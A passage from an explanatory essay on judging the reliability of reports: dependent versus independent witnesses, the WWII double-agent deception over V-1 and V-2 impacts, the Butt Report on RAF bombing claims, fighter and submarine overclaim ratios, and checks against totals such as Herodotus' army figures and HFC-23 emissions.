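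Analysts find it hard to assign the two grades independently. Baker and colleagues (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, found that US Army analysts on an exercise gave most reports matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, so the number added little to the letter. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked Army intelligence officers what the grades meant as probabilities, and their answers for the same grade differed widely. One officer's "2" may therefore be another's "3", and neither can be used directly in Bayes' rule.

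The top grade for information, "1", means that other sources confirm the report, but the code does not require anyone to check where those sources got their information.

### Three reports or one report three times

Suppose three observers each report that the depot burned, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the observers worked independently, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the three reports raise the probability from the 20% in the bomber example (odds of 1 to 4) to 94%. If the second and third observers copied the first, they would have repeated that report whether or not the depot burned, so their reports each have a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then 4, and the probability rises only to 50%.

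Most real cases lie between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose an observer working alone reports a fire 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't, which gives his report a likelihood ratio of 4. A second observer has heard the first report. Half the time he repeats it, and otherwise he looks for himself. Once the first has reported a fire, the chance that the second does so too is 90% if the fire was real (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% if it was not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so his report has a ratio of only 1.5. If a third observer behaves the same way, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9. The three reports together are worth little more than one and a half independent ones.

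Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. If two accounts misspell a village in the same way, one writer probably copied the other. Langlois and Seignobos warn that agreement in every detail is also suspicious, because people who watch the same event separately seldom notice or remember exactly the same things. But neither test will detect a group of witnesses whose stories were all written by one careful person who added small differences on purpose, as British intelligence did to deceive Germany in the summer of 1944.

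### The flying bombs and the agents in London

On the night of 12 June 1944, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that flew a set distance on a set course and then dived. According to *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (Evans and Delaney, 2018), Germany launched 10,386 of them against Britain by March 1945, and 2,420 landed in the London region. The launch crews in northern France could not see where the bombs fell, but to correct the range they had to know whether the bombs were landing short of the centre of London or beyond it.

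*Double cross*, a statistical study of the later V-2 rocket attacks, notes that no German aircraft photographed London between 10 January 1941 and 10 September 1944, so the Germans could not use aerial photographs to see where their bombs had landed. By September the launching sites in France had stopped firing. The Germans' two main sources were radio transmitters on a few of the bombs, which let direction-finders work out roughly where those bombs came down, and agents in London working for the Abwehr, the German secret service.

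Those agents worked for the British. MI5, the security service, had caught or taken over every agent that Germany sent to Britain, with the possible exception of one who killed himself. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved the agents' reports. He described the work in a 1945 report for MI5, later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). The Germans soon asked the agents for details of the flying bombs, he explains, and the agents could neither ignore the request nor simply lie. If a bomb hit St Paul's, reporting that it had hit a cinema in Islington was useless, because the Germans would soon learn the truth.

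More than two thirds of the bombs that reached Greater London in the first full day of firing fell south of the Thames, as Basil Collier records in *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of his official history of Britain's air defence. The bombs came from the south, so most were falling short. The plan was to make the Germans think the bombs were flying too far, so that they would keep the range short or shorten it further. According to Masterman, the agents were to exaggerate the number of bombs that fell in the north and west and keep quiet, where they could, about those in the south and east.

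An agent can do much of this without inventing anything. Suppose 30 bombs fall north of the river and 70 south of it, and the agents report 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Germany receives 27 reports from the north and 28 from the south, all of them true, and concludes that the aim is about right. The agents have made a bomb's chance of being reported depend on where it fell, and the German evaluator has no second record from which to estimate that chance.

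Jones describes a cleverer method in a passage from his 1978 memoir, *Most Secret War*, which *Double cross* reproduces. Photographs could show where a bomb had fallen but not when. The agents could report the true location of a bomb that had flown far but give the time of one that had fallen short. A German officer who matched the times against his launching records would think that the short bomb had landed in north-west London. If he later obtained photographs, they would show a crater where the agents had reported one.

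The two accounts disagree about whether the agents used this trick against the V-1. Masterman says times mattered only for the V-2, because it was doubtful that the Germans could match a reported time to a particular V-1. The historian's questions don't clearly settle which account is right. Masterman wrote within a year or so of the events and had the files, while Jones published more than thirty years later and was describing his own idea. But Masterman says that a separate body, the Home Defence Executive, devised the deception and that his committee had nothing to do with its details. Jones was closer to the design, so he may well be right about what he proposed, even if the agents did not always carry it out.

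The deception also raised a moral objection. The military chiefs approved the plan because the bombs had to fall somewhere, and it was better that they fall where fewer people lived. Evans and Delaney put the 1944 population density at 10,373 people per square kilometre in the inner boroughs north of the river and 6,842 in those south of it. The Cabinet rejected the plan because it did not want to be responsible for choosing who was hit. According to Masterman, permission came only in mid-August, when ministers told the agents' controllers to "continue" confirming the enemy's belief that he did not need to increase his range. The word "continue" suggests that the agents had already been doing so, but full authority covered only about the last two weeks of firing from France.

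### Why the Germans believed the agents

Jones reports that the Allies later captured a German map showing both the radio data and the agents' reports. Radio transmitters in some of the V-1s indicated that the bombs were falling short, while the agents' reports indicated that they were flying too far. According to *Double cross*, a note on the map said that the agents were particularly reliable, so there must be something wrong with the radio method. MI5 had not known that any of the bombs carried transmitters. The radio data were the one independent record that could have exposed the deception, but the German evaluator rejected them because he trusted the agents' false reports.

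He may have counted the agents as several witnesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluator starts with no opinion and that the radio plots are ten times as likely if the bombs are falling short as if they are flying too far. Suppose also that each agent's report is four times as likely if the bombs are flying too far as if they are falling short.

| How the evaluator treats three agents | Odds of too far to short | Probability of too far |
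|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 64 to 10 | 86% |
| One witness | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| Witnesses under enemy control | 1 to 10 | 9% |

In the first row, trusting the agents over the radio is the correct response to the evidence. The mistake is assuming that the agents' reports are independent, and more reports from the same agents could not correct that assumption.

Germany's many apparent witnesses in Britain amounted to one source, because the British controlled all their reports. According to an article on HistoryNet, the Spaniard Juan Pujol Garcia, whom the British called Garbo, had supposedly recruited 30 sub-agents. They included a Venezuelan businessman in Glasgow and an Indian poet in Brighton, and Garbo and his British controllers had invented them all. The committee also used agents who wrote letters to confirm what the radio agents had sent. When Germany wanted a new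 observer at the end of June 1944, it dropped one by parachute in Cambridgeshire with two radio sets and orders that included reporting on flying-bomb damage. He was Zigzag, a British double agent whom the Germans had trusted since an earlier mission.

One German informant, whom the British called Ostro, was outside their control. He sent the Germans reports on the bombs that were almost entirely false, and the Germans believed them too. His reports could have undermined the British deception, so the British plotted them on a map and adjusted their own agents' reports to bring the overall average to the point they wanted. Suppose Ostro sends ten reports whose average is a mile south of the centre, and the British want the average of all reports to be a mile north. If their agents send 20 reports averaging two miles north, the overall average is (20 × 2 − 10 × 1)/30, or one mile north. Ostro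 was a separate source for the Germans, but his reports could not serve as a check on the others because the British knew what he had sent and compensated for it.

The agents had earned their reputation, because a double agent has to send a good deal of true information to stay credible. Garbo, for example, had warned his German controllers of the Normandy landings just too late for the warning to help. He would have rated an A under the Admiralty code. A grade based on past accuracy is sound if the source's later reports resemble the earlier ones, but the British had supplied the accurate reports so that the Germans would believe the later false ones.

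The Abwehr officers who vouched for the agents also had reasons not to look too closely, since exposing an agent would have exposed them as well. Masterman thought they were as skilled as the British and traced most of their serious blunders to personal interest. An officer might be making money from an agent, gaining prestige through him, or keeping a comfortable post in a neutral country. In December 1944 the Madrid station was still urging Berlin to send Garbo the Iron Cross it had promised him, for fear of hurting his feelings.

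### Did the deception move the aim?

MI5 could not observe the German launching units it claimed to have influenced, and its main evidence was the pattern of craters in London.

The pattern of impacts gives little support to the idea that the deception changed where the V-1s fell. British analysts calculated that the average point of impact of 2,111 bombs that fell between 22 June and 31 August was in Dulwich, 5.6 kilometres south of Tower Bridge, which Evans and Delaney take as the most likely aiming point. Half the bombs landed within about 12 kilometres of the average. Even with that much scatter, chance could shift the average of so many impacts by only a few hundred metres, so the bombs were certainly falling short if the crews were aiming at Tower Bridge. But Jones had already placed the centre of the impacts near Dulwich after the first 24 hours, before the agents could have misled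 anyone.

The bomb's own faults are enough to explain the shortfall. An error of 5.6 kilometres is less than 4% of the distance from the French launching ramps, within the guidance system's specification. Evans and Delaney conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the V-1s fell. They also cite two histories, by Michael Howard and Dieter Hölsken, in which German missile officers say they did not change their aiming points during the campaign.

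The officers' statement that they had not changed the aim is weaker evidence against the deception than it looks. The agents' final instructions were to persuade the enemy that he had no need to lengthen his range, so the officers could truthfully say this whether the agents had persuaded them or been ignored. The crater locations don't help distinguish these cases either, since the average would stay in Dulwich in both.

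The captured map is better evidence, because it comes from inside the German organisation and shows that someone there rejected a correct plot of the shortfall because he believed the agents. Without their reports, he would have had a reason to lengthen the range, though the launching regiment might not have listened to him. The Germans were probably deceived, and the deception may have prevented a correction, but there is no good evidence that it pulled the bombs further south.

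MI5 made a stronger claim about the V-2, a supersonic rocket that no defence could stop. MI5 told Churchill it could conclude "with some certainty" that its agents' reports had shifted the mean point of impact to the north-east of London. Masterman says the point moved east by about two miles a week between 20 January and 17 February 1945. One of these agents was Rover, a Pole who had long since returned to his navy. A British radio operator had imitated his way of sending Morse, and when that operator died, a second man learned to imitate the first.

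*Double cross* tests the claim against the positions of 1,115 rockets. Many fell far from London, some around Norwich, and these can shift the overall average even if the aim at London doesn't change. When only the rockets grouped around London are counted, no clear eastward movement remains, and shifts of two miles a week occur in other directions throughout the campaign.

The same paper also argues that the V-2 was too inaccurate for the deception to have had a measurable effect, since rockets aimed at one point could land up to 30 kilometres away. This argument is less convincing, because averaging reduces scatter. The study assigns 679 rockets to the London group, or about 24 a week. With a standard deviation of 10 kilometres in each direction, the weekly average has a chance error of about 2 kilometres, and the difference between two weekly averages has a chance error of about 3 kilometres,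 so a single shift of two miles (3.2 kilometres) could easily be chance. Three such shifts in a row in the same direction would add up to nearly 10 kilometres. Chance would rarely produce that in any particular month, though it is more likely if someone picks the most striking month out of six.

The analysis also has a gap, because it leaves out any fortnight in which the centre of the nearest group lay more than 10 kilometres from Tower Bridge. If the deception had worked as well as Masterman thought, and moved the average outside London, the analysis could have excluded some of the weeks that proved it. The study removes most of the support for MI5's claim but does not quite disprove it. Walter Dornberger, who had led the rocket's development, wrote after the war that most intelligence arrived too late to correct the aim, which would explain how the Germans could believe the agents completely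 and still fire as before.

MI5 was further reassured by a scientist who had calculated how many more people would have died if the rockets had landed five miles further west each week. Christopher Andrew's authorised history of the service puts the figures at 1,300 more dead and 10,000 more injured. The scientist had never heard of the double agents, so he had no reason to flatter them, and Masterman felt entitled to claim a share in the lives saved. But the calculation estimates only the effect of the shortfall, not its cause, which the scientist himself believed was a German aiming mistake.

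## Comparing claims with records the claimant did not make

MI5's claim about the V-2 concerned a whole campaign, and no surviving record confirms or refutes it. A set of hundreds of smaller claims is easier to judge. If an independent record covers even some of them, the evaluator can use it to estimate how often the claimant is right, then apply that rate to similar claims she cannot check.

For each claim, she notes what the claimant says happened, where and when. She then looks in the independent record for an event that agrees on all three, within margins she has fixed beforehand, such as one hour and ten miles. Wide margins produce matches by chance, while narrow ones reject a true claim because somebody's watch was slow. Once an event has confirmed one claim, she crosses it off so that it can't confirm a second. She can then calculate the overclaim ratio:

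overclaim ratio = successes claimed / successes that an independent record confirms

If the record confirms 40 of 100 claims, the ratio of claims to confirmed claims is 2.5. Some of the other 60 claims may still be true. Suppose 50 of the 100 are true and the record detects 80% of those. It will confirm 40, giving a ratio of 2.5, when the ratio of claims to true claims is 2.

Comparing totals is quicker than matching each claim to a loss, but it can make the claimant look more accurate than they were. If pilots claim ten aircraft and the enemy lost five, the ratio of claims to losses is 2. But if only three of the claims match a loss, the ratio of claims to matched losses is 3.3. The difference arises because, in the totals, the two losses nobody claimed offset two of the false claims.

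### The Butt Report

For the first two years of the Second World War, the RAF's Bomber Command had little evidence beyond its crews' reports of where their bombs had fallen at night. Doubts grew when reconnaissance photographs showed that oil plants Bomber Command claimed to have put out of action were intact and working, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). In the summer of 1941, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, an economist on his staff, to compare the crews' reports with photographs taken from their own aircraft.

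Few bombers could take such a photograph. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) describes how the crew pushed a large flash unit out through the flare chute and exposed the film while the pilot flew level over the target, which pilots disliked doing. Interpreters at RAF Medmenham then identified the ground below. The crew operated the camera, so the photograph was not wholly independent of the claimant, but they could not make it show Essen if they were over woodland, and other people interpreted it.

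Butt examined photographs from about 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941. Some accounts put the number of photographs at 633 and others at 650, which is probably the same figure rounded. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. The first column of figures gives his results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles | Overclaim ratio | Successes expected from 100 claims |
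|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 | 3 | 33 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 | 67 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 | 4 | 25 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 | 15 | 7 |

These figures are all shares of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets. About a third of the aircraft that took off made no recorded attack, because they turned back, broke down or found nothing to bomb. Of 300 aircraft sent out, about 200 would therefore report an attack and 67 would have come within five miles of the target. That is one in three of those that reported an attack but 22% of those sent, which agrees with the one in five that *Bomber Command in Crisis* gives for all aircraft on a mission. The overclaim ratio is based on the 200 that reported an attack, since a crew that turned back and said so has claimed nothing.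 An officer deciding how many aircraft to send needs the share of all 300 that came within five miles.

The five-mile test was generous because a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, much of it farmland around most targets. Many of the aircraft that passed had still bombed fields, so if "attacked the target" means hitting it, the true ratio is at least 3.

The Air Staff had been planning on much greater accuracy. In July 1941 it ordered moonlight attacks on railway yards in and around the Ruhr, expecting about 90 bombers to attack each time with an average error of 600 yards. At Butt's rate for the Ruhr, nine of the 90 would have come within five miles of the target, and even at his rate for a full moon, only 36 would have.

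### The RAF's objections and the missing list of cameras

Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, replied that the weather over Germany had been very poor in June and July, that the photographs covered only a tenth of Bomber Command's sorties (flights by individual aircraft), and that inexperienced navigators had probably taken their pictures too long after releasing the bombs. He added that only 24% of German bombers tracked over Britain had reached their target area.

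The German figure makes Butt's result easier to believe, because it shows that finding a target at night was hard for everyone. Bad weather could explain why crews missed, and Cherwell himself admitted that conditions had not been ideal, but the crews' reports were still wrong, because they had claimed successful attacks in that same weather. Even under a full moon, three in five claims failed the test.

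A sample of a tenth of the sorties is large enough if those sorties are typical. With 650 photographs, chance would shift a result of one in three by only about four percentage points either way. Aircraft on the same raid flew in the same weather, so the photographs were not fully independent. Even if each of the 100 raids counts as a single observation, the margin is only about nine points.

Late photographs could distort the results more. A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour covers three miles in a minute, so one that bombed its target and took its picture 100 seconds later would fail Butt's test. Butt acknowledged that crews had not taken nearly half of the pictures at the moment of bombing. He kept those pictures because he could compare each one with the navigator's own estimate of his position when it was taken. A large difference meant that the navigator was lost, regardless of where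 the bombs had fallen.

Whether the tenth was typical depends on which crews had the cameras. Bomber Command had 13 cameras in December 1940, 75 in March 1941 and 200 by September. Suppose the best fifth of crews found their targets half the time and the rest a quarter of the time, for an average of 30%. Photographs from only the best crews would show 50%, overstating the average by 20 points, while photographs from only the other crews would show 25%, understating it by 5 points. *Bomber Command in Crisis* gives the number of cameras but not who carried them, so nobody can tell from its figures which way the photographs were biased.

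Later results suggest that the early cameras had not gone mainly to poor crews, because accuracy got worse as more crews received cameras, although autumn weather may be part of the reason. In September 1941, Bomber Command set up an Operational Research Section, a group of scientists who analysed its raids. The section's first review covered the next three months and found that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target. According to the Air Ministry, about 70% of the photographs that crews said they had taken over Stettin on three raids that September showed places more than four miles from the city centre, and several showed places two or three times as far away.

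Butt also had to leave out the photographs that nobody could place on a map, and this could have biased his result in either direction. Crews whose photographs showed only cloud were probably lost, so leaving them out made the bombing look more accurate. But a crew directly above a burning town might bring back only streaks of light from the fires, and leaving out those photographs had the opposite effect. Interpreters later learned to plot an aircraft's position from the streaks alone, and showed that some crews whose photographs they would once have discarded had reached the target.

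Portal was right that the study had serious flaws, but they would have to be enormous to explain the gap between its one-in-three figure and the crews' own account. Bomber Command's examinations of photographs in April and June 1941 had already shown that the crews were much too optimistic. The findings are a reliable rough measure of how far to discount the crews' reports, but the exact rates for each kind of target are less certain.

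Honest mistakes could produce these results. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, many crews were certain they had bombed the town, and some described recognising features of the town and river. Night photographs showed that nearly all of them had bombed forest fires and possibly decoys. Canada's official history of its air force reproduces a furious memorandum in which Sir Arthur Harris, then head of Bomber Command, complained that a forest fire was one of the easiest kinds of fire to recognise.

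### Why an average ratio does not transfer

Suppose an intelligence officer in August 1941 receives 100 claims of successful attacks on the Ruhr and has no photographs. If she applies Butt's overall rate, she will credit 33 of them, but if she applies his rate for the Ruhr, she will credit only 10. Using the overall rate would make her overestimate the successes more than threefold, even though the figure is correct and comes from a sound study.

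The 25% rate for Germany as a whole would have misled her too, because it was too high for the Ruhr and too low for the rest of the country. Butt estimated that a target in the Ruhr was four times as hard to find as one elsewhere in Germany, which puts the rates at about 10% in the Ruhr and 40% elsewhere. For the average to be 25%, about half of the attacks he examined in Germany must have been on the Ruhr.

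An average also changes when the mix of targets changes. If 80 claims come from French ports and 20 from the Ruhr, Butt's rates support 55 of the 100, and the overclaim ratio is 1.8. If 20 come from the ports and 80 from the Ruhr the next month, the rates support 21, and the ratio is 4.7. Someone who saw only the two ratios might conclude that the crews had become much less honest.

The crews could have the same reporting habits everywhere. The imaginary crews described earlier report a hit 95% of the time when they hit and 60% of the time when they miss. If 56% of them hit the target, two thirds of their claims are true, as over the French ports. If 6.5% hit it, one tenth are true, as over the Ruhr. An overclaim ratio therefore depends on how hard the task is as well as how reliable the claimant is. Before applying it to new claims, the evaluator has to ask whether the new claimants succeed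 about as often as the ones she has already checked.

Butt gave separate rates for place and moonlight, so two rates apply to a raid on the Ruhr under a full moon, and neither is accurate for that combination. There is no valid way to combine them without going back to the photographs and counting the raids that fit both categories, which might leave only a handful of pictures. Narrower categories fit new claims better, but their rates rest on less evidence.

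Ratios also go out of date. By the end of the war, crews had radio and radar aids that did not exist in 1941, and according to the Air Ministry, 95% of bombs fell within three miles of the aiming point. Dividing the crews' claims by three at that stage would have meant rejecting most of the true ones.

### Aircraft claimed on 15 September 1940

The RAF announced that it had destroyed 185 German aircraft on 15 September 1940, the day usually treated as the climax of the Battle of Britain. The BBC's *Victory for RAF in Battle of Britain* attributes 176 of these to fighters and nine to anti-aircraft guns. The RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2* puts the number of claims at 183 and says that German records show 56 losses, while the BBC's *Battle of Britain Day* gives 61. The overclaim ratio is between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the figures used.

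German units reported their losses to their own headquarters, and a unit that hid a loss risked going without a replacement, so these reports are much better evidence than Germany's public statements. The Nazi Party newspaper claimed that the Luftwaffe had destroyed 79 British aircraft that day, when the RAF had lost about 31. The German Embassy in the United States correctly protested that the British total for German losses was too high, but American newspapers ignored it. That was reasonable, since an embassy would have protested either way.

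The ratio for 15 September was unusually high. For the whole battle, from 10 July to 31 October, the RAF Museum gives 2,692 aircraft claimed and 1,733 lost, a ratio of about 1.6. Without 15 September, the ratio is 1.5. An evaluator who assumed that the most famous day was typical would have estimated a ratio for the RAF's other claims about twice as high as the real one.

The size of the fighting on 15 September probably explains much of the difference. When many fighters attack the same formation, several pilots may truthfully claim the same bomber, like the three crews who reported one fire. Suppose 60 bombers fall, two pilots claim each of them, and pilots make another 60 claims for bombers that dived away trailing smoke but got home. That makes 180 claims for 60 losses. Of the 120 excess claims, 60 are second claims for real losses and 60 are for bombers that got home.

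Matching claims with losses by time and place separates the two kinds of error. Double claims cluster around a single loss, while a claim for a bomber that got home has no loss near it. A squadron can correct double counting by dividing the credit for each aircraft among the pilots who fired at it, but this doesn't correct claims for bombers that got home. To check whether a bomber was shot down at all, the squadron would need film from the fighter's gun camera or a wreck on the ground.

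The German records also list 643 aircraft damaged during the battle. If British pilots had claimed every one of these as destroyed, those claims would account for two thirds of the excess. Most of the false claims would then have come from pilots who had hit an aircraft but overestimated the damage.

The returns are weaker evidence about who deserved the credit, because they show how many aircraft Germany lost on 15 September but not how many were shot down by fighters and how many by guns. If the gunners' nine claims were all true, the fighters destroyed at most 47 of the 56 aircraft, and their ratio was at least 3.7. If the gunners hit nothing, their ratio could have been as low as 3.1.

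### American submarines: claims, credits and revisions

The captain of a submerged submarine at night might have only sounds as evidence of a sinking. During World War II, the American submarine force was thought to have sunk about 4,000 Japanese ships totalling 10 million tons, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee (JANAC), which the US Army and Navy set up in January 1943, published the official post-war count in *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947). Its members compared reports from their own forces with captured documents, prisoners' statements and lists from Japanese shipowners and the Japanese navy ministry, and all of them had to agree on each assessment. JANAC's *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses* credits American submarines with 1,314 ships and 5,320,094 tons.

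The overclaim ratio is 3.0 if one counts ships but 1.9 if one counts tons. The ships that JANAC credited averaged about 4,000 tons and the claims it did not credit averaged about 1,700, so claims against small ships were much less likely to be credited. One reason is that JANAC left out merchant ships of less than 500 tons and many small craft that the Japanese navy had taken over. John Alden, a retired US Navy commander writing for the Naval Submarine League, has identified 56 sunken picket boats, mostly converted fishing vessels, that JANAC did not count. A captain's truthful report of sinking one of them therefore counts as an overclaim. Before calculating a ratio, the evaluator has to check that the claims and the record cover the same things.

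That rule explains only part of the gap. In an earlier article for the Naval Submarine League, Alden compared captains' reports with Japanese radio messages that the Americans had intercepted and decoded during the war. The Japanese sent these messages without knowing anyone else was listening. On 27 April 1944 the submarine *Trigger* fired at three passenger-cargo ships and claimed all three. According to the messages, one had sunk and the other two were undamaged. In November 1943 the captain of the *Crevalle* reported four hits and a big explosion at the bow of an escort carrier, and claimed it as sunk. According to a Japanese message, three torpedoes had done no damage to the ship.

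Alden believes the captains reported what they thought they saw and heard. Many relied on a distant flash, an explosion at the expected time or a mark that vanished from the radar screen. The most convincing false sinkings probably came from defective torpedoes that exploded too early, directly between the submarine and its target, so the ship seemed to blow up.

Alden found about 350 intercepted messages with information about torpedo attacks that nobody had yet confirmed, and about 57% of them showed that the torpedoes had missed or that the ship had evaded them. That share is higher than the miss rate for all the submarines' attacks, because other records had already confirmed many of the successes and Alden was looking at the attacks that remained.

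Sometimes the captain had hit the ship but was wrong about the result. Unless someone tracks each ship by name, the same ship can then be counted as sunk more than once. The *Permit* reported sinking the naval oiler *Shiretoko* in September 1943, having last seen it low in the water. Two months later, the Japanese were towing it home for repair when the *Scorpion* damaged it again. It was back at sea by October 1944, when the *Cod* torpedoed it, but it still reached Singapore. Army aircraft finally sank it in February 1945.

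Senior officers accepted nearly all such claims during the war, and patrol reports contain little sign that anyone told the captains how often they were wrong. Alden suggests that this made captains less careful to make sure with a second attack. The intercepted messages also contained overwhelming evidence of faulty torpedoes, but he thinks the delays in fixing them make sense only if the officers responsible never saw the details.

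The records used to check the claims also had errors. The Americans received some messages incomplete and only partly decoded others. Different Japanese ships shared the same name, and the characters of a single name could have several readings. In its early months, JANAC also credited some submarines with ships it called "Unknown Maru" (*maru* is a common ending for the names of Japanese merchant ships), and 26 of these credits stayed in the final list. Because these credits had no named ship to match, they rested largely on the claims they were supposed to test.

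When several submarines attacked one convoy, JANAC sometimes credited the wrong boat. Alden could detect these errors by comparing the time of each torpedo salvo in patrol reports with the time of each hit in Japanese convoy histories. Sinkings by mines are even harder to credit to the right boat, because a submarine that lays a mine is usually far away when a ship strikes it. The Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Submarine Mining Successes During World War II* notes that JANAC attributed five sinkings to submarine-laid mines without naming any of the boats.

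Alden takes the close agreement between the intercepted messages and the post-war records as a reason to trust both, but he also thinks JANAC had access to most or all of the messages. If so, some of the agreement may come from copying.

By January 2000 Alden had concluded that about 130 ships should be added to the submarines' credits and about 60 removed. That raises the total by 5%, from 1,314 to about 1,384, and lowers the overclaim ratio only from 3.0 to 2.9. Individual boats' scores change much more, because many of the errors cancel out in the total but not in any one boat's score. Alden questions the credits of 143 submarines. JANAC's list was therefore reliable for judging what the submarine force had achieved, but much less so for judging which captain had sunk the most ships.

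In the earlier article, Alden re-examined almost 2,900 torpedo attacks and was left with about 150 in which the evidence for a hit seemed strong but no Japanese source confirmed it. Some of those captains were probably mistaken, while others may have sunk ships whose records no longer exist. Further matching can't distinguish the two groups unless another record turns up.

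## Checking reports against totals they must add up to

An evaluator who has no second record of the individual events may still be able to measure their total. If many parties each report an amount, their reports must add up to that total, allowing for errors in the reports and the measurement. Auditors make similar comparisons, called analytical procedures.

Suppose five factories on a lake each report discharging 20 tonnes of salt a year, or 100 tonnes together. All the water leaves by one river, where a gauge measures 130 tonnes of salt a year. The background rate is about 10 of those tonnes, which wash out of the rocks whatever the factories do.

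gap = measured total − background − sum of reports

The gap is 20 tonnes. To know whether 20 is a lot, the evaluator needs the likely error in each figure. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

uncertainty of the gap = √(error in total² + error in background² + error in sum of reports²)

Suppose the gauge has a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the background 3 tonnes, and each of the five factories' figures 2 tonnes. The factories' errors partly cancel, so the sum of their reports has a standard deviation of 2 × √5, or about 4.5 tonnes. The uncertainty of the gap is then 11.4 tonnes, and a gap of 20 tonnes is only 1.8 standard deviations. With a better gauge, accurate to 4 tonnes, the uncertainty falls to 6.7 tonnes and the same gap is 3.0 standard deviations, which is hard to explain by chance. But if all five factories bought the same faulty meter, their errors add up instead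 of cancelling. The sum of their reports is then uncertain by 10 tonnes, and the gap is again only 1.8 standard deviations, even with the better gauge.

A small gap between the measured total and the sum of the reports doesn't show that every factory reported accurately. If a factory hides 5 tonnes, a fifth of what it discharges, the missing amount would fall within the measurement uncertainty even with the better gauge. If one factory reports 20 tonnes too little and another reports 20 too much, the errors cancel and there is no gap.

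### How long a road Herodotus' army would need

Even when nobody measured a total, there may be a limit that it cannot have exceeded. In his *Histories* (1920 translation), Herodotus estimated the size of the forces with which the Persian king Xerxes invaded Greece in 480 BC. For example, he multiplied 1,207 ships by 200 men to get 241,400, and guessed that another contingent numbered about 300,000. The translation on Perseids, a website of Greek historical texts, gives his total as 2,641,610 fighting men. He thought that the servants and supply crews were at least as numerous, which brings the total to about 5.3 million. The figure of 2,641,610 looks as precise as a head count only because he added exact-looking products to round guesses.

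Hans Delbrück, a professor of history in Berlin, argued that historians could test reported army sizes against numbers from much later wars, because armies in every period have to move and eat. He told a London audience in *Numbers in History* (1913) that if Herodotus' figure for the Persian army were true, the last men could not have left Susa, beyond the Tigris, until the first reached Thermopylae in Greece.

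In 1932 Robert von Fischer, a retired Bavarian general, calculated how much road the Persian army described by Herodotus would have filled. Book and Sword's *The Number Problem in the Persian Wars 480-479 BCE* (2019) summarises his arithmetic. On a single road with no room to march alongside, 10,000 infantry, 2,000 cavalry and 700 two-horse carts take up at least 21 kilometres, or about a day's march. Herodotus gave the land army 1,700,000 infantry and 80,000 cavalry, about 148 times as many soldiers, so at the same spacing it would stretch about 3,100 kilometres. Von Fischer allowed for a baggage train with as many people as the army itself and got at least 4,000 kilometres. The men at the rear would have needed seven months to reach the place where the front had halted.

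The figure remains implausible under any reasonable change to the assumptions. If the army marched in four such columns side by side, each would still be 1,000 kilometres long, and the rear would arrive about 50 days after the front. The Persian fleet could have carried food, but food delivered to the end of a road would not shorten the column marching on it.

The calculation is much less useful for choosing among smaller figures. Frederick Maurice, a British general who had walked the ground near the Hellespont, thought its food and water could support at most 150,000 soldiers, along with 60,000 other people and 75,000 animals. At von Fischer's spacing, those soldiers would stretch about 260 kilometres and take about 12 days to pass one point, which is slow but possible for an army that marches in separate bodies. Von Fischer preferred a figure of 40,000 soldiers, who would stretch 70 kilometres.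 An account published by the Iran Chamber Society infers from the ranks of the Persian officers that the army normally had 300,000 infantry and 60,000 cavalry, and argues that Xerxes doubled it for this campaign. The doubled army would take about two months to pass. Maurice's and von Fischer's figures differ partly because Maurice was looking for the largest army that could have made the march and von Fischer for the most practical one.

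Delbrück went much further and put the Persians at no more than 20,000 to 25,000, fewer than the Greeks. The length of the column doesn't support a figure that low. He relied partly on the fact that Xerxes spent about a fortnight in Athens without taking Megara, twenty miles away, which he could explain only by a shortage of men. But Xerxes might have had other reasons to wait, since his fleet was about to fight at Salamis. Delbrück also pointed out that the Swiss claimed to have beaten a far larger Burgundian army in the fifteenth century, although documents show that the Swiss army was larger. That is a good reason to distrust victors who say they were outnumbered, but it doesn't give the size of Xerxes' army.

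Delbrück's comparison with the Franco-Prussian War is also weaker than his argument about the marching column. In 1870 Helmuth von Moltke had 400,000 men in his first line, nine railway lines, the telegraph and a trained staff, but little more than two of his ten available corps fought at Vionville. Delbrück concluded that reports of ancient armies of that size must be false. Moltke's troubles are some evidence against the reports because they show that such an army is very hard to command, but they do not set a physical limit as the road does.

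We also cannot tell from the road who invented the figure of millions. Von Fischer thought that Greeks who had never seen a large army had honestly overestimated its size, and that the number grew as people repeated it for a generation before Herodotus wrote it down.

### HFC-23: reported cuts and a rising concentration

When a gas breaks down slowly, it builds up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure the total without entering a factory. HFC-23, which lasts for about 228 years, is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can destroy the gas by burning it. China and India, which together made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, reported that they had greatly reduced their HFC-23 emissions after 2014. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total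 expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) compared those reports with measurements of the gas in the atmosphere.

They used measurements from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania that can sample the air up to 12 times a day. In 2018 the average concentration was 31.1 parts per trillion and rising by 1.1 parts per trillion a year.

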